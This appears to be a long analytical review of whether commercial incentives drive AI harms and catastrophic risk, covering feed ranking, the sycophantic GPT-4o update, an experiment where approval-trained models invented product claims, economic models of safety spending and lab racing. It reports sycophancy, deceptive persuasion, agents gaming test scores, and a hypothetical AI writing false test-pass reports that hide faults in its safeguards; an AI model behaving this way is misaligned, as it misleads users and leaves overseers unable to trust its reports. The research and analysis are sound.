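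*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users professed with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from the accounts they followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the kinds of post that X's ranking favoured tended to go against them, with a correlation of −0.15. This suggests one way a platform can misjudge what its users value.

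Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are part of the reason. People mostly liked and shared posts that fitted their values, but they also replied to posts they disagreed with. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose a like counts for 1 point and a reply for 27. A friend's holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.127. An infuriating political post has a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.29. The platform shows the infuriating post first, and if the user replies to complain, the platform has a reason to show them more posts like it.

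This explanation is still tentative. The researchers had usable data on likes, shares and replies from only 149 people, and few of those reactions were replies. The mismatch was also much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a second study it disappeared for Republicans.

When Milli and colleagues ranked the roughly 20 posts they had for each user by what that user said they wanted, the new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer posts from the reader's political opponents. The share of political posts attacking those opponents stayed about the same. Some of the hostility in feeds therefore comes from what people ask for, and a platform run as a charity might show it to them too.

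Platforms may also not need to rank by engagement alone to protect their profits. Those that sell advertising earn more when people stay longer, which is a reason to rank by engagement. But Milli and colleagues report that some companies kept more of their users after adding survey answers to their ranking. They also cite an experiment in which showing people fewer hostile posts did not reduce how much they liked and shared. If these results hold up, platforms could remove some of the hostility without losing revenue, much as the hospital could have enrolled more Black patients without giving up savings.

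### How approval becomes a training signal

A feed can only choose among posts that already exist. A language model produces new text, so rewarding it for approval changes what it says. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, described the process in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025):

1. Developers take a model that has already learned from a large amount of text and train it on examples of ideal answers.
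2. They give the model a request and have it write several responses.
3. They score the responses on several measures, called reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it.
4. They adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to produce high-scoring responses and less likely to produce low-scoring ones.

They repeat the last three steps many times. The result depends on which signals they use and how much weight each one gets.

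Suppose a user asks whether to put all her savings into a restaurant, and the model writes two answers. The candid one points out that her plan leaves no money for rent after March. It scores 0.8 on a general measure of quality and 0.4 on how much users like it. The flattering one praises her courage and scores 0.6 on quality and 0.9 on liking. If liking counts for 20% of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66, but at 40% the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64. In the second case, training makes flattery more likely, even though nobody at the company chose to make the model flatter people.

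Researchers call this habit of telling people what they want to hear *sycophancy*. It is hard to say whether a commercial motive caused it in this example, because a charity running a free advice service might well train its model on the same thumbs-up ratings. Users' reactions are easy to collect in large numbers, and there is no formula for a good answer to a question about someone's savings.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

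On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could affect people's mental health or make them depend too much on the assistant. It has not said how many people the update harmed.

By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

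OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's community forum, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account published on 2 May, OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, fresher data and changes to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal.

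OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before it released the update, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured it. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the model scored well on standard tests, and a small number of users in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response and later called this "the wrong call".

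OpenAI measured success in trials like this one partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and it had just trained the model to do well on that feedback. The trial was therefore unlikely to reveal that the model had learned to please people at their own expense. The hospital software passed its accuracy checks for a similar reason.

The harm fell on OpenAI's own users, which helps explain why the company acted so fast. Unlike a woman who is never shown a job advertisement, they could see ChatGPT's flattery and complain about it. OpenAI withdrew a version that had done well in its trial, and it promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future releases even when the metrics were good. A company that cared only about approval scores would have had less reason to do either, though it might still have feared for its reputation.

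Market discipline of this kind works best against obvious flattery. A model that subtly agreed with people a little too often might have kept its good scores without anyone objecting. This would fit an essay on Schneier on Security, which complained more than a year after the withdrawal that major models still flattered users, though it offered no measurements.

In its account, OpenAI does not mention revenue or competitors, but a company explaining its own mistake has reasons to describe it as an honest one. The episode is good evidence that approval is a risky training signal, but weaker evidence that the pursuit of money led OpenAI to use it. The decision to release the update despite the testers' doubts looks more like a response to economic incentives, though a non-profit laboratory with the same encouraging figures might also have released it.

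### What advertising adds

ChatGPT began showing advertisements in 2026, which could strengthen the incentive to please. A company that sells advertising space within conversations can earn more when people keep talking, so it would have the same reason as a social media platform to reward whatever holds attention. With a flat monthly fee, a company still wants its customers to renew, but it earns nothing extra from a longer conversation and has to pay for the computing.

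Advertising also adds a third party. Someone who asks an assistant which pushchair to buy wants good advice, while the manufacturer wants a sale. Labelling advertisements and keeping them separate from the answers would limit this conflict, as long as the company didn't also train its model on clicks or purchases. If it did, the model could learn to encourage a purchase in the answers themselves.

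A useful test would compare the ad-supported version of an assistant with its paid, ad-free version. If both gave equally flattering answers, advertising would be an unlikely cause. If flattery grew only in the ad-supported version, after the company began to earn money from longer conversations, that would be strong evidence that the incentive caused it.

### Models trained to win customers, voters and likes

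In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when language models are trained on their success with an audience. According to Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?*, the title comes from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who used Moloch, a god associated with child sacrifice, as a name for competition that leaves everyone worse off.

They trained two small models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each has about 8 billion parameters, the numbers that developers adjust in training. The models had three jobs:

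- To write sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronic goods.
- To write campaign speeches from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress.
- To write social media posts from news articles.

El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source each time. They used 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and a different 1,024 for testing.

Another model, GPT-4o mini, simulated the audience by playing 20 characters, many of them from films, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter British actor from *Galaxy Quest*. For each product, the model in training wrote two pitches. Each character gave its thoughts and chose one, and the majority decided the winner.

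El and Zou then trained the model on these choices in two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning*, they discarded the losing text and trained the model to imitate the winning one, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. In *text feedback*, they did the same but also trained the model to predict what each character thought of the two texts, so it could learn why a text won as well as which one did.

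Finally, the trained models competed against their untrained versions, and a larger model, GPT-4o, checked all the texts for harmful content. The table gives the percentage of texts GPT-4o flagged, averaged over three checks.

| Flagged content | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
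| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populist language in elections | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not mention its material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials". After text feedback, it described the case as soft and flexible silicone, which was not in the product description.

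### How large the effects were

The best-known figure from the experiment is a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media. It refers to Qwen trained with text feedback, whose flagged posts rose from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49. More than 95% of its posts still passed the check. With the same training for the same task, Llama's share of flagged posts fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though its posts became more popular with the simulated audience.

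The headline figure for sales, a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, is much less reliable. Llama's flagged pitches rose from about 23 in 1,024 to about 27 after training. Across the three checks of the untrained model, the flagged share ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, a wider spread than the difference between the trained and untrained averages.

The abstract also combines results from different training runs. It pairs the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation with a 6.3% increase in sales, but the 6.3% comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, when misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populist language. The "increase in sales" is based on a win rate rather than a count of sales. The trained model won 56.3% of its contests with the untrained one, instead of 50%. El and Zou's abstract for ICML 2026, a leading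 machine learning conference, has the same figures and pairings.

GPT-4o checked for something narrower than the labels "disinformation" and "populism" suggest. For disinformation, it checked whether a text contained numbers or quantitative claims missing from the source. It flagged a post that gave the death toll of a bombing in Pakistan as 80 when the article said at least 78. This test would also flag a true number that the model writing the text had learned elsewhere, and would miss a lie that contained no numbers. For populism, GPT-4o checked for phrases such as "take back", which a speech can use without deceiving anyone.

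El and Zou compared GPT-4o's checks with human judgements on 100 texts, 20 in each of five categories. People agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of the 20 texts in four categories and on 16 in the unsafe acts category. This suggests that GPT-4o handles obvious cases well, but only about ten texts in each category were harmless, too few to detect a small rate of false alarms. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged even one honest sales pitch in a hundred, false alarms could account for most of the misrepresentation measured in Qwen.

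### Whether competition caused the deception

Unlike in the other cases, El and Zou could compare the same model before and after they introduced the reward, which comes close to testing the reward's effect directly. But the reward was not the only change, because the training also had each model imitate its own earlier writing. A better comparison would include a model trained on pitches chosen at random. If that model also made up claims such as the silicone watch case, the audience's preferences would not be the cause.

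Some of the results give evidence for this worry. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen misrepresented products over 50% more often than before, but it won only 50.1% of its sales contests, so the false claims evidently didn't win it many extra customers. El and Zou report a strong correlation between success and harmful content in eight of ten cases, but each correlation is calculated from at most three versions of one model.

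A revised version of the paper repeats the experiment with a different simulated audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they live in a city. The trained models again won more often. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18.0% on average and populist language by 19.3%. Disinformation in elections did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 5.7%. The models could therefore win votes without adding more disinformation, and what they learned depended on the audience used in training.

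El and Zou also tested whether real people would respond like the simulated ones. They showed 49 pairs of product descriptions to participants, who preferred the text-feedback version of Llama to the untrained one in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. This rate is close to the one with simulated customers. The statistical test treats each choice as independent, but all 925 came from just 38 people, so the result is somewhat less certain than it appears. The human test partly answers an objection in *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, a DeepLearning.AI summary that called the small number of simulated characters a significant limitation.

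But these participants didn't buy anything. A real customer who receives a plastic watch case instead of a silicone one can return it, leave a bad review or complain to a regulator, and deceptive selling is illegal in the United States. A politician's opponents can check her figures. The experiment measured which messages succeed when nobody discovers the truth. El and Zou accept that real users might penalise invented claims, which would reduce the effect. Economic models address more directly whether such penalties are enough to make firms careful.

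The experiment is more realistic for claims that customers can't check, such as how long a battery will last after three years. It might also become more realistic if people let AI assistants do their shopping, because one model would then be writing for another. The method is cheap enough for even a small online shop to try, since one training run took an hour or two on a single specialised chip. OpenAI's service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train one of its models on campaign speeches, but they met no such barrier for sales or social media.

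A seller who trained a model in this way could end up with a deceptive one without wanting it. He could tell the model to be truthful, reward it for sales, and never read most of what it wrote. If the false pitches sold better, he would profit at his customers' expense. This supports the weak form of the common-cause claim, because penalties for false advertising would give him a reason to check. The strong form is less well supported, because the models already invented facts before this training, and Llama invented more numbers on social media before it was rewarded for likes than afterwards.

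### From false sales pitches to loss of control

Falsely describing a watch case as silicone is a matter for consumer law. The false description could also be evidence about catastrophic risk if the training that produced it would lead a far more capable system to deceive the people responsible for controlling that system.

The best reason to take this possibility seriously is that El and Zou told the models to stay faithful to the facts, yet training on the reward made them less faithful in most of their tests. A company that wants honest reports from a powerful AI system will probably also tell it to be honest. Suppose the system develops software, and managers approve or reject its reports on its own work. They are more likely to approve a report that says all the tests passed. If they can't check the tests, training on their approval would reward a convincing false report as much as a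 true one. A system that learned to write such false reports could hide faults in the safeguards people rely on to control it.

That argument depends on deception spreading from one task to another, which El and Zou didn't test. They checked the sales models only on sales pitches and the campaign models only on speeches. They cite earlier work by Betley and colleagues, who found that models trained on narrow sets of unsafe examples became harmful or deceptive in unrelated situations. But Betley and colleagues deliberately chose unsafe examples, whereas more than 95% of the sales pitches in El and Zou's tests were apparently honest. Training on mostly honest text might not spread dishonesty at all.

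It is also unclear whether the models were deceiving anyone in the sense that matters for control. A person who lies about a watch case knows what it is made of, but a small language model may add "silicone" just because many watch cases are silicone. Researchers could test this by asking the same model, outside the sales task, what the description says about the material. If it answered correctly but still wrote "silicone" in its pitches, that would look more like deception than guesswork.

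Like the hospital's cost forecast, approval and sales are targets that people choose and can inspect, so they provide little evidence about the hidden aims that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. OpenAI knew which reward signals it had changed, and it could restore the old version of GPT-4o because the new one had no means of resisting. The episode shows how developers can reward the wrong behaviour, which is only one of the steps needed for a loss of control.

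Commercial pressure could still make that step more likely. El and Zou cite a study by Kaczér and colleagues of one way to limit the spread of harmful habits, which is to keep the model close to its original behaviour during training. This reduced the problem but also made the model perform worse. A company whose customers compare performance but can't see the risk would have a reason to leave the protection out. The incentive would then work through a technical weakness, as in Brauner and Chan's account, and either a better incentive or a protection that didn't reduce performance could break the link between commercial pressure and the risk.

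The most doubtful part of the argument is that dishonesty learned from selling carries over to other work, and an experiment could test this. Researchers could train one model on the pitches that sold best and another on pitches picked at random, then give both an unrelated job, such as fixing software and reporting the results to its owner. If the model trained on the best-selling pitches hid more of its failures, dishonest marketing would be a warning that AI may become hard to control. If both models were equally honest, the harm from training on sales would probably be limited to selling.

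## Economic models of how much firms spend on safety

Economists have built models of when the fear of returned goods, lost customers or fines makes firms careful. The models don't predict that firms underspend equally on preventing ordinary errors and shared catastrophes. Firms may even spend too much on preventing errors that raise their own costs while spending too little on preventing a loss that falls on everyone.

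### When a firm bears only part of the loss

In a hypothetical example, a company worth $40 billion is about to release an AI model that has a 1.6% chance of causing a disaster. The disaster would bankrupt the company and cost the world $10 trillion in total. Each round of safety testing costs $100 million and halves the remaining risk.

| Round of testing | Risk afterwards | Expected loss the company avoids | Expected loss the world avoids |
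|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.8% | $320 million | $80 billion |
| 2nd | 0.4% | $160 million | $40 billion |
| 3rd | 0.2% | $80 million | $20 billion |
| 10th | 0.0016% | $0.6 million | $156 million |
| 11th | 0.0008% | $0.3 million | $78 million |

The company buys two rounds of testing, because a third would cost $100 million and save it only $80 million. For the world as a whole, every round up to the tenth is worth its cost. The eight additional rounds would cost $800 million and prevent almost $40 billion in expected losses. The company estimates the risk correctly but leaves it at 0.4% because other people would bear 99.6% of the loss.

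Now suppose that the worst the model could do is give customers bad advice, at a total cost of $45 billion, and that the company would bear $40 billion of this through refunds and lost business. A third round would save society $90 million, which is still less than the round costs. Two rounds are therefore best for society, and the company buys two. The company wants profit in both cases, but here it would bear most of the loss.

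### Ordinary errors in a supply chain

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that provides a language model and at least two competing firms that pay to use it. The firms could be travel agencies with a chatbot that sometimes gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. When it does, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine, while the provider loses nothing directly. Both can make such accidents rarer by training the model on more safety data. They all want only profit, and they act in this order:

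1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over a fee.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and compete for customers.

An agency's own safety training, k, follows this formula:

k = max(0, T − n^ρ), where T = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

T is the agency's target for safety training. It rises with b, the cost of accidents to the agency, and with A, how much profit the agency loses when its costs go up. It falls with λ, the price of safety data. β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as the amount of data grows. n is the provider's training, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well that training carries over to the agency's work.

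Suppose β is 1, ρ is 0.5 and bA/λ is 10,000, which makes the target 100. If the provider trains on 900 units of data, they are worth 30 to the agency (the square root of 900), so the agency adds 70 of its own. If the provider trains on 1,600 units instead, worth 40, the agency adds only 60, and its customers are no safer. An agency that loses nothing from accidents has a b of zero and adds no training. The American hospitals were close to this, since few patients could know the software had passed them over.

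Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from its rivals, but customers who switch agencies are not a gain for the industry. With five agencies selling fairly similar trips (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β at 1, the formulas give each agency a target 1.9 times the level that would maximize industry profit.

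Customers may nevertheless get too little safety. Tsoy's main measure of welfare adds customers' gains from their purchases to the industry's profit, but leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers. By that measure, the five agencies still overspend by about 9%. When an appendix adds this harm to the same example, the agencies spend too little if, for each dollar that accidents cost the agencies, customers suffer more than about 22 cents of additional uncompensated harm that training could prevent. Counting harm to outsiders, such as a job applicant whom an employer's chatbot wrongly rejects, would make underspending even more likely.

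More competitors would not necessarily make chatbots safer. In this example, an agency with four rivals has a target 20% lower than an agency with one rival does, because it sells less and so gains less from cutting its costs.

The provider can spend too little even by the industry's own standard. It has some reason to invest because agencies will pay more for a safer model, but each agency negotiates separately, so the provider receives only part of what its training is worth to all of them. If the agencies pay a subscription, the two sides have equal bargaining power, ρ is 0.5, and the agencies do some training of their own, the provider does about a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. The agencies would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but separate negotiations don't produce such a deal. Tsoy also sketches a market with several providers and finds that competition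 lowers their fees but leaves safety spending the same, if switching is costly for agencies.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and the formulas would not suit them. Tsoy assumes that accidents increase in proportion to use, become steadily rarer as safety data grow, and cost little compared with what an agency earns. An agency can use last month's count of chatbot mistakes to estimate what another batch of training would save, but there are no past human extinctions from which a company could estimate the chance of one.

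### AI agents that put everyone's income at risk

Pinter's model does include a shared loss, though it falls far short of extinction. Owners hand computing capacity to AI agents, which may use some of it to raise a test score instead of doing useful work. Each agent has capacity A and picks the amount to divert, b, that makes this sum as large as possible:

m × profit(A − b) + f(b)

The first part is the firm's profit from the capacity the agent leaves for useful work, multiplied by m, the share of profit the firm can expect to keep given the risk of an economy-wide loss. The second part, f(b), is the test score. The more capacity the agents divert in total, the more likely the economy-wide loss becomes.

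The agents divert less than they would if wages stayed the same. If they all divert more, firms have less AI doing useful work alongside their staff, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, and the agents place some value on profit.

The shared risk weakens this restraint. An economy-wide loss would reduce firms' profits without changing the agents' test scores, so as the loss becomes more likely, useful work becomes less attractive and the agents divert even more capacity. The same economy can therefore end up with very different levels of diversion. In one of Pinter's examples, the agents might divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity, depending on how much they expect one another to divert. The risk formula implies roughly a 14% chance of an economy-wide loss at the lowest level and almost 99% at the highest.

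Firms can also buy too much AI. Their owners consider the income they would lose in the shared disaster, but each is one of countless small investors and treats the probability of the disaster as fixed. In one example, firms install 1 unit of AI capacity when 0.86 would be best for people. This matters for catastrophic risk because the investors create too much of a danger that they share. The finding applies less well to a handful of large AI companies, since each could see that its decisions affect the risk.

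In Pinter's model, owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for software that doesn't work. Without a shared risk, owners buy too much verification. When every firm verifies more, useful production expands and wages rise, so each firm gains less than it expected. If there is a shared risk, owners may buy too much or too little. The case for moving a little money from AI capacity to verification is clearer, because this would reduce the risk without reducing useful output.

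In an economy with two industries, some firms can buy too little AI instead of too much. Suppose one industry makes software, the other makes devices, and customers need both. If the device makers install more AI, they produce more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. The agents at the software firms then have more reason to do useful work. In Pinter's numerical example, those agents divert 61% of their capacity, while the agents at the device makers divert only 0.25%. Adding one unit of capacity at the device makers reduces total diversion by 0.021 units and makes people better off, so the device makers invest too little. A small charge on AI capacity helps people if it applies to software firms and hurts them if it applies to device makers.

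When Pinter varied how strongly the agents valued their test scores, extra capacity at the device makers helped people in 25 of 27 combinations. But if customers can easily substitute one product for the other, extra AI no longer reduces total diversion, so there is no longer a case for more investment.

To judge how large these effects might be, Pinter asked four language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to estimate the parameter values for an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms over one year, and collected three answers from each. Their central estimates imply that agents would divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, with a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of an economy-wide loss. The shared risk added almost nothing to the diversion.

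These figures are AI systems' guesses about how AI systems would behave. Pinter acknowledges that the low level of diversion is largely an assumption that the language models supplied. Some of the models' more pessimistic scenarios gave much worse outcomes, including two with chances of a loss of about 68% and 83%. The survey counted any event that destroyed at least 5% of output as an economy-wide loss, so even the high figures provide little evidence about extinction.

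### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several development teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so it has a reason to skimp on them to finish first.

In a simplified example, two teams race to build AI. Each has a safety level from 0 to 1, and the winner's level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. A team's speed is its skill minus its safety level. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, the other team's safe victory at 0.6, and a disaster at 0. The 0.4 difference between the two safe victories is called *enmity*, though it can include lost profit as well as dislike. Both teams know that the leader is 0.2 ahead in skill.

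If the leader chooses a safety of 0.6, losing is worth 0.36 to the other team (0.6 × 0.6). That team would instead cut its own safety to just under 0.4 and overtake, because winning would then be worth almost 0.4. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.5. Losing is then worth 0.3 to the other team, which would gain nothing by catching up because it would have to cut its own safety to 0.3. The leader wins, with a 50% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the enmity were 0.2 or less, the leader would take every precaution.

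In *Racing to the precipice*, more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More teams tend to narrow the leader's advantage. If each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two teams is one-third with two teams and one-sixth with five.

Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger also grows when teams know more about one another. Suppose two teams have random skills and an enmity of 1. If neither team knows either team's skill, each chooses a safety level of 0.5. If both skills are public, the winner's safety level averages one-third, because a leader who can see a close rival cuts precautions to stay ahead.

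*AI race*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the model applies to any technology where the first team gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and teams can speed up by relaxing precautions. These conditions limit how much of today's harm the model can explain. A health insurer that adopts a prediction tool a year after its rivals still has its customers, and the Dutch tax administration had no competitors. Racing doesn't always lead to carelessness either. Drug companies compete to be first, but regulators require trials before a company can sell a new medicine, so skipping them wouldn't help it win.

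Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, argues that AI development has the same structure as competition over working hours. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour working week by the end of the century. Output per hour has since risen about eightfold, but people still work roughly twice as long as he predicted. Dasdan's explanation is that a firm that uses new technology to shorten the working week loses ground to firms that use it to produce more. A trap of this kind needs five conditions:

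- Several actors decide independently.
- Each chooses between two options, one of which harms the others.
- The harmful option pays better for each actor, whatever the others do.
- All of them would be better off if everyone chose the harmless option.
- Nobody can easily enforce an agreement to choose it.

Dasdan argues that both working hours and AI development meet all five. Even if that is right, two problems with the same structure need not have a common cause. A law that limited the working week to 30 hours could release employers from their trap without making AI developers more careful. The argument therefore supports using the same type of solution for both problems, but not the claim that one reform would solve both.

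### Owners who would die too

If Facebook never shows a woman a job advertisement, she may miss a job, but Facebook's shareholders lose nothing. If an AI company caused human extinction, its shareholders would die too, so even a completely selfish owner has a strong reason to prevent it. This strengthens the objection that companies may tolerate present harms but still guard against catastrophe.

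It also casts doubt on Dasdan's third condition. Suppose racing earns an owner an extra $5 billion and adds one percentage point to the chance of extinction, whatever rivals do. Racing is the better choice only if the owner would accept an added 1% chance of death for $5 billion. Many people would refuse, especially if they were already rich.

Owners might still take smaller risks, because they would bear only a tiny share of the loss. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company, and releasing a model early would earn the company $5 billion and add a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction. Her share of the gain is $500 million. If she would want $100 million to accept that risk to herself and her family, she comes out $400 million ahead. If each of the world's other 8 billion people would want $1,000 to accept the same risk, they would want $8 trillion in total, which a selfish founder would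 ignore.

She might also treat a one-in-a-thousand chance as negligible. But if companies made 100 such releases, the chance that at least one ended in extinction would be almost 10%.

Limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, matters more for disasters that people survive than for extinction. The company in the testing example would lose its $40 billion whether the disaster cost the world $1 trillion or $10 trillion, so it would buy two rounds of testing either way. The rule doesn't protect owners from extinction, because they would lose their lives as well as their shares.

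Owners may also greatly underestimate the risk. Travel agencies learn about their chatbots' errors from complaints, but a model that could cause extinction might behave well in every test and then fail in a situation nobody had tested. The more useful it looked in those tests, the harder it would be to keep it off the market.

When many companies judge the danger separately, the most optimistic one can decide for everybody. Suppose ten companies could each release a system that is too dangerous, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one company releases it is 65%. This could happen even if all ten cared only about human survival. Better incentives would help only if the hope of profit had made the companies too optimistic.

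Fear of rivals can persuade even an owner who takes the danger seriously to release a risky AI system. Suppose she thinks her system has a 1% chance of causing extinction. She also thinks that if she holds back, there is an 80% chance that a less careful company will release a system with a 2% chance of causing extinction. Holding back would then leave a 1.6% risk, so if her release would stop the rival's, she concludes that it makes everyone safer, including herself. Her rivals may reason the same way about her, but the companies can't all be the most careful. If her release makes her rivals hurry instead of giving up, it adds to the danger.

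A penalty might not deter this owner unless it also restrained her rivals, because she thinks somebody else would otherwise build a worse system. By contrast, Meta's settlement over housing advertisements reduced the skew on its own platform without any promise from its competitors.

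## Frontier AI companies under competition

The companies that train the most capable AI models warn the public that their technology could cause a catastrophe, and keep building it. Many of their own leaders and employees blame competition for part of the danger, and Anthropic has withdrawn a promise to pause because its rivals might not pause too. But in 2026 both Anthropic and its main competitor, OpenAI, stopped valuable work for weeks without being ordered to, so the companies evidently have some choice despite competition.

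Competition can affect whether anyone builds a dangerous system, how soon they build it, and how carefully. A remedy for one of these may do nothing for the others. For example, a rule that delays every new model by a year might not make any company test its models more carefully.

### Why companies build systems they call dangerous

OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, promised in its 2018 charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-minded project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. But its need for capital gradually changed the organisation.

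In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The non-profit still appoints the board, although people often describe the change as the end of non-profit control. But it gave up most of its financial interest. It now owns about a quarter of the shares, and OpenAI abolished the cap on what investors could earn. Investors strongly influenced the restructuring. Under a deal announced in March 2025, the Japanese firm SoftBank could cut a $40 billion funding round to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

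It is harder to tell whether the restructuring made OpenAI less careful, because the non-profit's control was already weak. When its board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, most employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

Fear that other developers will be careless can also lead people to start a competing company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he and his co-founders expected to make AI less dangerous than it would be if their company didn't exist. They planned to build it carefully, publish their safety methods and put pressure on other companies to match them. They would not have had this reason to start the company if nobody else had been building powerful AI.

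Yet rivalry is only one of Amodei's stated reasons for continuing. He rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes people can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on a rival, and that rival is a foreign government. If a company had no competitors but its leaders held the other two beliefs, it would probably build the same systems, only later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong. If Amodei is wrong, removing Anthropic's competitors would not correct his error of judgement.

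### Whether one company can slow down alone

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to create tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They argue that no single company or country can slow this development alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

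Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, the game theory term for the kind of trap Dasdan sees in competition over working hours.

The signatures are better evidence of what employees believe than of what would happen if their company slowed down. Signing required little sacrifice. Fortune (2026) describes the wording as careful and slightly vague, and the signers asked for the means to slow down later rather than a pause now.

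In September Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom" and that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second needs its rivals' consent, and the government's help where such an agreement would raise legal problems.

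Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives drive the race but points out that Anthropic was winning it. The company had recently been profitable for two quarters in a row, was preparing to go public, and was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is. The leader is therefore best placed to slow down alone, and it also has reason to favor an agreement that makes it harder for anyone to catch up.

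Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, giving the company another reason to avoid delay, since it now answers to public shareholders as well. According to Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, the company had warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

On 30 November Amodei announced a small limit that Anthropic would adopt on its own. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic also wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days.

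The difference between those two periods helps show how much rivals matter. A given model is equally dangerous either way, but Anthropic is prepared to wait four to six times as long if its competitors must wait too. This is close to the comparison that the common-cause claim needs, which is between the same company's behavior under two sets of incentives. However, it compares an action with a proposal. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and a first step, so Anthropic may lengthen it voluntarily, and the company might be less willing to support a 90-day wait if Congress were about to require one.

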